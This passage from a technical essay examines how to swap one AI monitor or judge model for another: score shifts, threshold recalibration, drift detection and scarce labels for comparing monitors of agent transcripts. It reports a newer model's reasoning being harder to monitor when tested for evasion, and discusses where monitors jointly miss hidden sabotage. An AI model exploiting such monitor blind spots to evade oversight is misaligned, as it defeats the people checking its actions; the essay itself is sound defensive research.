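A monitor often has something definite to find, such as a deleted database. A model grading research has much less to go on, and newer models have made little visible progress at this task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60% of them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general benchmarks for agents.

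Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. They usually had to combine one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Agreement was 83% when a single other researcher had scored both, but there were only 50 such pairs.

The sampling error on 92 pairs is large. If a model guesses, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 percentage points, so it will usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would have averaged about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ran from about 41% to 60%. The true error is probably larger, because the 92 pairs reuse just 50 proposals.

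Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so it may have some real skill, but the difference is only 11 pairs. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported, at about two and a half standard errors. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and no web search. If so, both could probably do better, and nobody knows which would improve more.

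If a newer model scored near chance on the same test, that would not show that models are getting worse at this. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7 points if their mistakes are independent, so a score of 50% would be less than one and a half standard errors below Fable 5's. It would still be evidence against a large improvement, because a model as good as the researchers would almost never score near 50% on 92 pairs.

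A model that guesses at random should get about half the pairs right, so a score well below that would suggest that the model consistently prefers something the researchers don't. Fable 5 had this problem on part of the test. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. On those 18, according to Baig and colleagues, models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, which the rubric had told them not to focus on. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. A better prompt may therefore fix what looks like a lack of ability, though a 17-point gain on 18 pairs is only about three pairs.

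Progress looks very different in experiment design, a related skill. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the human experts with less than half the compute. The frontier models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the doubling time is nearly 15 months by final score. These models can correct themselves after seeing the result of each experiment. A monitor that reads a finished transcript gets no such feedback, so rapid progress at research doesn't imply equally rapid progress at monitoring.

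### How much a release date is worth

The agent's release date also matters, because newer agents can be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to the new model having more control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and needing fewer written steps. If a developer replaces the agent and the monitor at the same time, recall could fall even though the new monitor is better than the old one.

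When several generations separate A from B, as with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5, the developer can expect B to be a much better monitor even before running any tests. When B is a successor of similar size released a few months later, the best guess is a small improvement, but a decline is quite possible. When B is a new small model and A is an older large one, their release dates are nearly useless for predicting which is the better monitor.

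These invented but plausible numbers illustrate the middle case. A has 80% recall. Because B is newer, the developer guesses that its recall is 83% at the same false-positive rate, with a standard deviation of 6 points, which leaves about a 30% chance that B is worse than A. The developer then runs B on 200 planted cases, and it catches 150, or 75%, with a standard error of about 3 points. Weighting the guess and the test by their precision gives an estimate of 76.7%. If the developer had ignored the release date and started from 80%, the estimate would have been 76.0%. After 200 planted cases, the three-point difference in the starting guess changes the estimate by less than one point, provided that those cases resemble the real ones.

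## How scores change when a judge model is replaced

Monitor B caught 150 of the 200 planted cases, but that number depends on the score at which B raises an alarm. If the developer kept monitor A's threshold of 7, the test measured both how well B recognises bad transcripts and how B uses the 1 to 10 scale. A careful rubric doesn't remove differences in how monitors use the scale. Apollo Research adjusted its rubrics so that a leaked password and a deleted file would get the same score if they did comparable harm, but its monitors still scored some transcripts several points apart.

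Version shift is the change in scores caused by replacing the judge model while the cases stay the same. Replacing the judge or changing other parts of a grading system can make old results useless for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, cautions against comparing its scores directly with most of those in earlier reports, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content once released. By the time it could check the forecast against real use, it had changed its simulation pipeline too much for a fair check to be feasible.

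### Three ways for a scale to move

Zhang and Yang model a judge's score as

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

The z terms are the judge's assessments of a case on separate criteria. These criteria might be soundness and novelty for a research proposal, or the harm done and the effort to hide it for an agent's transcript. The weights w set how much each criterion counts. The offset b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g converts the total into a score that always rises with it. A new model can change b, the weights or g, and each change calls for a different response.

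A change in b alone shifts every score by the same amount and keeps the cases in the same order. If B's scores are all one point below A's, the developer can calibrate for the change by lowering the alarm threshold from 7 to 6, which flags exactly the same transcripts as before.

If B weights the criteria differently from A, it can rank transcripts in a different order. Suppose A gives harm and concealment equal weight. One transcript has harm 8 and concealment 2, another has harm 4 and concealment 6, and A scores both 5. If B puts 30% of the weight on harm and 70% on concealment, it scores the first 3.8 and the second 5.4. No formula can convert A's scores to B's here, because it would have to turn 5 into both 3.8 and 5.4. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that a single increasing conversion exists if B's weights are A's weights multiplied by a positive number. With any other weights,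 a sufficiently varied set of cases will contain pairs that A and B rank in opposite orders, and the developer has to rescore the old cases with B or keep A.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares how Claude and GPT-5 graded pairs of answers for political even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex, or in which one side received a noticeably more persuasive answer. Claude marked such pairs down. Anthropic suspects that the two models give different weight to parts of the grading prompt.

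Finally, g can flatten, giving nearly the same score to cases the model still assesses differently. Calibration can't repair this, because a constant score carries no information about the cases. The developer then has to withhold the new judge or find another way to use it.

### Three upgrades and 348 proposals

Zhang and Yang compared open-weight judges across three upgrades, showing which of these changes occur in practice. They used 348 research proposals that came from machine-learning conference submissions and that human reviewers had already rated. Of these, 48 (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) formed the anchor set, a fixed set of labelled cases that every version of a judge scores. The other 300 formed a wider pool. The study took 14,882 judge calls in six stages. Before each stage, the researchers locked the prompts, code and planned analysis so they could not choose a flattering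 analysis afterwards.

Qwen's newer judge was more lenient than the one it replaced, so the common assumption being tested, that newer judges are harsher, does not hold as a general rule. The shift was nearly the same on the anchors (0.31 standard deviations) as on the pool (0.33, or roughly half a point), and it mostly moved all scores by the same amount.

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool, where the margin of error includes zero. The pool average was small because two larger shifts partly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 on the third of proposals that the human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest. So the ranking of the proposals also changed, probably for the better, since Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings,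 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. Using it instead of Mistral-Small 3.1 to pick the top 30% of proposals would have changed 59% of the selection. That figure is hard to interpret because, with 93 of every 100 proposals tied, the tie-breaking rule fills at least 23 of the 30 places. In another comparison in the same paper, the turnover for the three upgrades ranges from 34% to 52%. Mistral-Small 3.1 was also erratic, changing 38% of its own top 30% when it scored the same proposals twice. The tied scores are therefore better evidence of a fault than the turnover is.

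Mistral-Small 3.2 failed at turning its assessments into scores. It still wrote a different rationale for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones, which its predecessor did not. Rewording the scoring prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. On 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with planted bugs, its most common score accounted for only 31% of its verdicts, so testing it on code would not have warned a developer about the problem with proposals.

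The upgrades account for only part of the turnover. When Qwen 3.5 was run a second time, 24% of its top 30% changed. Upgrading added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, beyond the average turnover from rerunning the old and new versions. A developer who runs the old and new versions once each and compares their lists will therefore attribute much random turnover to the upgrade.

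### The same facts, different scores

Greater knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain why newer models score differently from older ones. If it did, giving both versions the same facts should close the gap. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma by having a separate model extract factual statements from each proposal, then giving both versions those statements along with the proposal. The gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, and the margin of error included no change.

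They also tried a placebo, a packet of statements about the research area that were no help in judging the proposal, such as a definition of reinforcement learning. For Qwen, the gap was 0.32 standard deviations with the rubric alone, 0.24 with the real facts and 0.15 with the placebo. The placebo narrowed the gap more than the real facts did, though that difference could be due to chance. Any effect the packets had seems to have come from their format.

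The test was narrow. The researchers kept evaluative statements out of the packets, which matched only about 5% of the problems human reviewers had found. An expert's notes might match more. Packets listing actual defects matched 29% and narrowed Qwen's gap, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral showed no effect.

There is also some evidence that old and new versions respond to different things in the same text. Another model compared their written rationales for proposals whose scores had changed by at least a point. It classified the two versions as making the same assessment but scoring it differently in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. This casts doubt on the formula's assumption that the z terms stay fixed when the model changes. It also means that a monitoring team can't expect added background in the prompt to put B on A's scale, even if it makes B a better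 monitor.

### An audit before the swap

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new judge scores anything that matters. The old and new judges both score the same test cases, called anchors, preferably several times. The anchors must come from the kind of work the judge will do and include set numbers of clean and flawed cases.

The audit checks resolution first. If more than half of the new judge's scores are the same number, or if its average scores for clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, the developer should not deploy it. Mistral-Small 3.2 fails both tests. The share of identical scores is the more reliable sign, because Mistral failed the separation test in only about half of the trials when the researchers resampled the anchors.

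If resolution is intact, the audit next compares how the old and new versions rank the cases, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of cases and 0 when they agree and disagree equally often. It also calculates τ between repeated runs of each version to measure how well that version agrees with itself. If τ between the old and new versions is lower than both self-agreement figures, the order has changed more than chance would explain, and the developer should rescore old cases or keep the old judge.

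The audit covers the origin only after that. The developer should calibrate if the two versions' scores fall on opposite sides of the existing cut-off for more than 10% of the anchors.

Applied literally, the test of order would stop nearly every upgrade. Qwen's τ between versions was 0.61 on the pool, below its self-agreement values of 0.70 and 0.68, yet Zhang and Yang treat Qwen as a case for calibration. Gemma's and Mistral's τ values are also below their self-agreement. The rule needs a margin based on how much reordering a team can tolerate.

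Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds for separation and disagreement, then tried it on two more pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger v4-pro was 0.42 more lenient than its v4-flash. Both new judges kept their resolution but disagreed with the old ones on 12.5% and 16.7% of the anchors, so the audit called for calibration. These trials left out the test of order, which GPT-5.5 would have failed because its τ of 0.85 was below the self-agreement values of 0.89 and 0.92.

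The anchors also understated GPT-5.5's shift, which was 0.73 standard deviations on 220 proposals from the pool. The two versions disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail decisions, and calibrating on the anchors cut this to 19%. Calibration helped less with Qwen, where the average error in predicting new scores from old ones fell from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma it made the predictions worse, partly because Gemma 3 had given all the anchors scores between 6 and 8. A straight line fitted to part of that narrow range would convert an old score of 4 into −1.7. Anchors for a monitor should therefore cover the whole scale, with plenty of cases near the alarm threshold.

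About 24 well-chosen anchors were enough to reach the right diagnosis for healthy judges. The thresholds are conventions that the researchers formalised after seeing much of their data, and they rest on only three upgrades and two later pairs. Agent transcripts can also be far longer than research proposals, and the cases that matter most in them are rare. The sequence of checks therefore probably carries over to monitors better than the numbers do.

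### Accuracy can stay level while verdicts change

An earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), mostly measured how often a judge picked the same answer from a pair as people did. It compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, on four datasets. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced a gain that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only on two datasets. On one of them, a deliberately tricky set named LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better or worse than the one before it, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points.

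This evidence is about ability and can miss a loss of comparability. A judge that picks the better of two answers doesn't need a scale, so testing its picks can't reveal a shift in the scale's zero point. Verdicts can also change while accuracy stays the same, because two judges that each decide 85% of pairs correctly can disagree on as many as 30% of them. Conversely, Zhang and Yang's test of order can't show whether a reordering is an improvement without an outside verdict, such as the reviewers' ratings. A developer choosing between A and B needs both kinds of test.

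Yang and colleagues also recommend logging raw outputs and every failure to read a verdict, after a problem in their own experiment with debating judges. The software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not count how often this happened. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points during some debates, but nobody can tell how much of that rise came from the debate. A new monitor that formats its answers differently could produce the same kind of false improvement.

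### Telling a changed judge from changed cases

All these audits depend on the developer knowing when the judge changed. If the developer calls the judge through an alias, the model behind it can change without the developer noticing, so a drop in alarms could come from a change in the monitor or in the agents' behavior.

A judge can also become less accurate without changing. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied judges that lost agreement with human raters because the cases had changed, and found that rewriting the prompt using recent ratings could restore it. A judge with a rewritten prompt is a new judge and needs its own check against the anchors. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), most judges trained for the job have trouble with answers from models newer than those they trained on, and less trouble with answers from older ones.

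*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product under evaluation by having the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of human-labeled cases, called anchors. In the main set-up, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five new cases. Li tracked the gap between the judge's score and the human label and compared it with the starting average. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge.

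A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the team runs it once. If the team uses it to check the gap again after every score, a false alarm becomes much more likely. In Li's simulations, a common test used this way raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

Li uses a betting test instead. The test starts with a stake of 1 and, before each rescoring, bets that the gap will be above its starting average. A second test bets that it will be below. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10. This holds however long the test runs and however often anyone looks at it, so statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

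Each rescoring multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(g − q). Here g is the new gap and q is the starting average, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient and every new gap is 0.05 above the starting average. With λ at 1, the stake grows by 5% each time and passes 10 at the 48th rescoring. Real scores vary, so detection usually takes longer. Li also set a higher threshold of 100 for the chatbot answers because the tests covered five criteria in two directions each.

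Li tried this on a real model change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. On the chatbot answers, it typically needed about 500 new cases, which meant about 100 rescorings. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 cases, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

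A stricter judge is a harder test, because it can set off the alarm for falling quality when the product has not got worse. Li's rule attributes a quality alarm to the judge if the anchor test has already raised an alarm or raises one within a set number of cases afterwards. With a window of 300 cases and a prompt that made the judge stricter, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries. In agent monitoring, the dangerous change is a judge becoming more lenient, so the developer should also investigate a drop in alarms.

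The method has three limitations. If the judge and the cases both change, the rule reports only the change in the judge. A change confined to one topic, such as transcripts about databases, may not show up in the average over all anchors. The human labels can also go out of date when the developer's standards change.

### Resetting B's threshold

For a planned swap, the developer can score the whole anchor set with B at once and choose a new threshold from the results. Suppose the set contains 2,000 harmless transcripts and 100 planted bad ones. With its alarm at 7, A flags 20 of the harmless transcripts, or 1%, and 80 of the bad ones. B is more lenient, with these invented results:

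| B's alarm threshold | Harmless transcripts flagged | False-positive rate | Bad transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 of 2,000 | 0.25% | 71 of 100 |
| 6 | 20 of 2,000 | 1% | 90 of 100 |
| 5 | 70 of 2,000 | 3.5% | 95 of 100 |

At A's old threshold, B appears to be the worse monitor. At a threshold of 6, B has the same false-positive rate as A and a recall of 90%. If these rates hold for the 100,000 transcripts a week, B would catch about 14 of the 20 bad ones with 250 false alarms at a threshold of 7, and 18 with 1,000 false alarms at 6. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch one more bad transcript and add 2,500 false alarms.

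The 1% estimate is based on only 20 flagged transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.5%, or about 600 to 1,500 false alarms a week. An anchor set of 48 cases may be enough to diagnose a version shift, but it is too small to estimate the false-positive rate, since a monitor with a 1% rate would usually flag none of the harmless cases.

Harmless transcripts are easy to get. Only 20 in 100,000 live transcripts are seriously bad, so a random sample of 2,000 will usually contain none. The developer can treat the whole sample as harmless without labelling it, and pick the threshold at which B flags 1% of it. But measuring recall requires labelled bad transcripts, which are much harder to get.

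Whole-number scores can make it impossible to set a threshold that flags 1% of harmless transcripts. If B flagged 5 harmless transcripts at a threshold of 7 and 70 at 6, no threshold would give that rate. Averaging several runs of B on each transcript would produce finer scores but cost more. If B's scores had collapsed as Mistral's did, every threshold would flag either nearly all transcripts or almost none.

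The new threshold returns the reviewers' workload to its previous level, but B may still flag different transcripts than A did. In the example, B misses 10 of the planted cases, and A may have caught all 10. Before retiring A, the developer should look at those cases, have A score every anchor several times, and store the results.

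## Getting labels to compare monitors

Most online learning algorithms for weighting experts assume that the right answer becomes available after every prediction. This is rarely true in monitoring. Labels on live transcripts are scarce and often late, and people mostly label transcripts that the current monitor has flagged.

### Labels follow the incumbent's alarms

Suppose A raises the alarms while B runs in shadow on the same 100,000 transcripts, 20 of which are bad. A catches 16 of the 20. B catches 15 of those 16, plus 3 of the 4 that A misses. Each monitor also has 1,000 false alarms, 400 of which are the same. Reviewers open only A's 1,016 alarms. On the 16 bad transcripts they find, A's recall is 100% and B's is 94%, although the true figures are 80% and 90%. B's three extra catches aren't counted because nobody opens those transcripts.

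The same selection makes A look worse on false alarms, since reviewers see all 1,000 of A's but only 400 of B's. An algorithm that weighted all errors equally would count 1,000 errors for A on the labelled cases, 401 for B and only 16 for a monitor that never flagged anything. The silent monitor would still have the fewest errors if every transcript were labelled, with 20 against about 1,000 for A or B. The loss therefore has to weight a miss much more heavily than a false alarm. If a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.01, the true weekly losses are 14 for A, 12 for B and 20 for the silent monitor.

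Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan's recall is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But applying the disease rate in each biopsied group to all patients with the same scan result gives about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the corrected recall is only 57%.

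### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied one-sided feedback in 2000 under the name "apple tasting". A learner must taste or discard each apple in a stream, and finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes. In monitoring, sending a transcript to a reviewer corresponds to tasting, and the bad transcripts correspond to the good apples because they are the ones worth finding.

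Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Take a learner that would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses if it always saw the right answer. With one-sided feedback, a randomised version of it can handle T cases with an expected number of mistakes of at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

The second term balances wasted tastings against wrong discards. The learner tastes a random share p of the apples it would otherwise discard, which wastes up to pT tastings. It discovers each wrong discard with probability p, so on average it makes 1/p wrong discards for each one it learns from, or M₋/p in total. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p is √(M₋/T).

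With 100,000 transcripts and an M₋ of 4, p is 0.63%, or about 630 random reviews a week. The guarantee also allows about 630 misses, so it is no help when only 20 transcripts are bad. It also gives a wasted review and a miss equal weight. Weighting a miss 100 times as heavily in the same calculation raises p to 6.3%, or 6,300 reviews.

The bound also assumes that one of the rules open to the learner is always right. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) covers the more realistic case in which the best of n experts makes k mistakes. Its mistake bound for a learner that doesn't randomise is of the order of √(T(k + log n)), while a randomised learner can achieve about k + √(T log n). A makes about 1,000 mistakes a week, nearly all false alarms. With k at 1,000, and ignoring constants and the small logarithms, the first bound is 10,000 mistakes and the second about 1,300. So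 a developer has good reason to choose some reviews at random, even if it also has a sensible fixed rule about what to review.

### Random queries and their variance

In label-efficient prediction, the learner can request the label of any case, up to a limited number of labels. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives matching upper and lower bounds for this problem. In a simple method from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the learner requests each label with a fixed probability ε. If it gets the label, it divides each expert's loss by ε. Otherwise, it records a loss of zero for every expert. With ε at 1%, a miss with a loss of 1 counts as 100 if an audit includes it and as 0 if not. The expected value is still 1, so the estimate is unbiased.

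The estimate from a 1% audit is also very noisy. Each miss's contribution to the estimate has a variance of (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 at ε = 0.01, and a standard deviation of about 10. A misses 4 bad transcripts a week, so in about 96 weeks out of 100 the audit will include none of them and the estimate will be zero misses. When the audit includes one, the estimate jumps to 100. After a year of weekly audits, the estimated difference between A's and B's weekly misses would have a standard error of about 2.8, which is larger than the true difference of 2.

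For n cases, m labels and N experts, the expected regret is at most n√(2 ln N/m), and no method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor. The bound per case does not depend on the amount of traffic, so a developer with ten times the traffic needs no more labels for the same average guarantee. But with two monitors, 100,000 transcripts and 1,000 labels, the bound on total regret is about 3,700, while the monitors' weekly losses are 14 and 12. Labelling every transcript would reduce the bound only to about 370. The theory gives a sound way to use random labels, but it does not guarantee that they will identify the better monitor soon enough to be useful.

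### How many bad cases a comparison needs

A random 1% audit covers 1,000 transcripts and finds 0.2 seriously bad ones a week on average, or one every five weeks. To see how far this falls short, suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 90% recall, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, which *Evaluation of microcapillary culture method for the isolation of Leishmania aethiopica parasites* applied in one-sided form to two ways of growing a parasite, gives the number of bad cases per monitor:

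n = [1.96√(2P(1 − P)) + 0.84√(P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂))]² / (P₁ − P₂)²

P₁ and P₂ are the two recalls, and P is their average. The answer is about 200, and the 1% audit would take about 19 years to find that many.

Cancer screening studies have the same problem, with less extreme numbers. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports a study that needed more than 25,500 participants for a 90% chance of telling 60% recall from 80%, assuming 0.8% of women would have the condition. Seriously bad transcripts in the running example are 40 times rarer than that condition.

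The developer can save labels by having both monitors score the same cases. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* explains that this paired design calls for McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that only one method got right with the number that only the other did. If A and B make independent errors, about 200 bad cases are enough for both together, instead of 200 each. If B alone catches 15% of bad cases and A alone catches 5%, as in the running example, about 155 are enough. If B catches everything A does and more, 77 are enough. Comparing A with a direct successor that shares most of its errors therefore takes fewer labels than comparing it with a model from another company.

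### Reviewing disagreements

Transcripts on which A and B agree don't help choose between them, since both are right or both are wrong. In the running example, they disagree on 1,204 transcripts. A alone flags 601, of which 1 is bad, and B alone flags 603, of which 3 are bad. Reviewers already read the transcripts A flags, so reading those only B flags adds about 600 reviews a week and finds 3 more bad transcripts. The same number of random reviews would find 0.12 on average.

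About 155 bad transcripts pass through in eight weeks, so the developer could settle the comparison in that time with about 4,700 extra reviews. That number of reviews is manageable, but eight weeks is slow because several more models could arrive before the comparison is done.

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm. Let x be the share of the total weight that belongs to experts predicting "bad". The algorithm requests a label with a probability of about 4x(1 − x), then divides the losses by that probability. If A and B disagree and have equal weight, x is ½ and the algorithm always requests a label. If they disagree and A has 90% of the weight, the probability falls to 36%. When all the experts agree, it is close to zero. The algorithm still has the same worst-case regret bound as one that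 receives every label, because regret is measured against the best expert and errors that all the experts share cancel out.

Those shared errors still matter to the developer. Reviewing disagreements along with the usual alarms shows that B catches 18 bad transcripts for every 16 that A catches. If both miss the same 1 transcript, their recalls are 90% and 80%. If both miss the same 21, their recalls are 45% and 40%, but the reviewers will have seen the same evidence. The cervical screening study also followed up only women with at least one positive result, so its main analysis compared the tests by the ratio of their recalls. To report absolute recall as well, it had to assume that almost none of the women who were negative on all three tests had disease.

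Statistical models can fill the gap only by adding assumptions. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) analysed two bowel-cancer tests given to 5,727 people, of whom 5,360 tested negative on both and were not examined further. With starting assumptions based on expert opinion and earlier studies, it estimated that the two tests together caught 81% of cases. The estimate was 40% with pessimistic assumptions and 95% with optimistic ones.

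If the monitors' errors are independent, we can estimate the number of bad transcripts as 16 × 18 / 15, or about 19, which is close to the true 20. But the estimate would still be about 19 if A and B had both missed another 20 bad transcripts. Apollo Research found that models from the same family make similar errors, which is a strong reason not to assume independence.

### Auditing what neither monitor flags

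To learn how many bad transcripts both monitors miss without making such assumptions, the developer has to audit a random sample of the 98,400 or so transcripts that neither flagged. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of them and find nothing bad. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then below about 3 in 1,000, so there could still be up to 295 bad transcripts among those not flagged, and the two monitors together might be catching only 6% of all bad transcripts. After a year of such audits with nothing found, the developer could say that at most about 6 bad transcripts a week get past both monitors, for a combined recall of at least 77%.

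*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) develops formal guarantees of this kind. They hold only if the labels are correct and the developer fixed the detector before seeing the labels. A developer who uses the audit's findings to improve B's prompt needs a fresh audit to certify the new B.

Sampling suspicious cases more heavily makes an audit more productive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. The system is more likely to sample items with more views and higher risk scores, but it gives every item some chance and divides each result by its sampling probability. If the model supplying the risk scores gets worse, the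 estimate becomes less precise but not biased. This would suit a developer who often changes monitors.

Suppose 3 of A's 4 misses score just below the alarm threshold, in a group of 5,000 transcripts. If the developer spends half of its 1,000 weekly reviews on that group, it will find an average of 0.3 misses a week, compared with 0.04 under uniform sampling. Each miss found in the group counts as 10, but each one found among the remaining 94,000 transcripts counts as 188, so a single miss there can still change the estimate greatly. Cronin and Vickers show how much such corrections can depend on a few cases. In their example, the corrected recall is 57% when 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans have the disease, 87% when 1 does and 100% when none do.

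Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when bad cases are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the recorded violations are false. At the same error rate, a weekly random audit of 1,000 transcripts in the running example would produce, on average, one false discovery and 0.2 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every discovery. Pinterest uses a language model to label items and checks its labels against people's. If a model labels transcripts for a comparison of monitors, it should not be closely related to A or B.

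Some systems request labels only when something seems wrong. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a safety classifier's internal state to estimate how often its verdicts are wrong, and call for an audit when signs of error become more frequent. In their simulations, this detected all ten new categories of harmful content, but the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the first alarm. In the running example, bad transcripts make up only 0.02% of traffic, so a developer who waited for such an alarm might never audit anything.

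### Late labels

A reviewer may need only minutes to judge a deleted database, but carefully hidden sabotage may go undiscovered for months. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) shows that a delay adds a fixed amount to the regret when the cases come from a stable random process, because old labels still describe current conditions, but multiplies the regret when the cases can change in any way. Monitoring moves towards the second situation whenever the agents change. If verdicts take three weeks and a new model appears every ten days, two more will have arrived before the developer gets its first verdict on B.

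The first labels to arrive are also likely to come from the easiest cases, so a developer who compares A and B before the slow investigations finish will mostly learn how well they detect obvious misbehaviour.

### Four sources of labels

Planted cases avoid both scarcity and delay. A developer can make 200 in advance, have A and B score all of them, and compare the results the same day. But planted cases may still not resemble real ones. Replayed incidents are real, but they favour the monitor that first caught them and become less representative as agents change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a simulation in which estimates of agents' performance based on 4,800 older labels were off by 0.077 on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new cases reduced the error to about 0.02, but in the running example, 12% of traffic is 12,000 transcripts a week.

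| Source | Seriously bad cases supplied | Main weakness for comparing A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | As many as the developer makes | May not resemble real cases |
| Replayed incidents | Few, and only past ones | Favour the monitor that first raised the alarm |
| Random audit of 1,000 transcripts a week | 0.2 a week | Takes years to separate the monitors |
| Review of about 600 alarms a week from B alone | 3 a week | Reveals nothing that both monitors miss |

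The developer can use planted cases and disagreement review to choose between A and B, and keep a small random audit running to look for what both miss. If B does clearly better on planted cases but its extra alarms on live traffic turn up almost nothing bad, the planted cases are probably unrealistic.

### A weekly routine at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes regular relabelling outside safety monitoring. At Netflix, LLM judges check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. They pass an explanation, send it back for revision or, after repeated failures, drop it. Each week people relabel about 300 explanations, with fixed shares from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that were dropped. Because the sample includes accepted explanations as well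 as rejected ones, it can reveal mistakes that reviewing only alarms would miss.

At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against these labels. The judge fails if its score on any measure is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. It needs at least 86% if three raters score 90%, 94% and 98%, but only 70% if they score 80%, 90% and 100%. This keeps the judge from failing just because a week's explanations were hard to rate, but a real decline can also go unnoticed when the raters disagree. With only three raters, the standard deviation is also a rough estimate.

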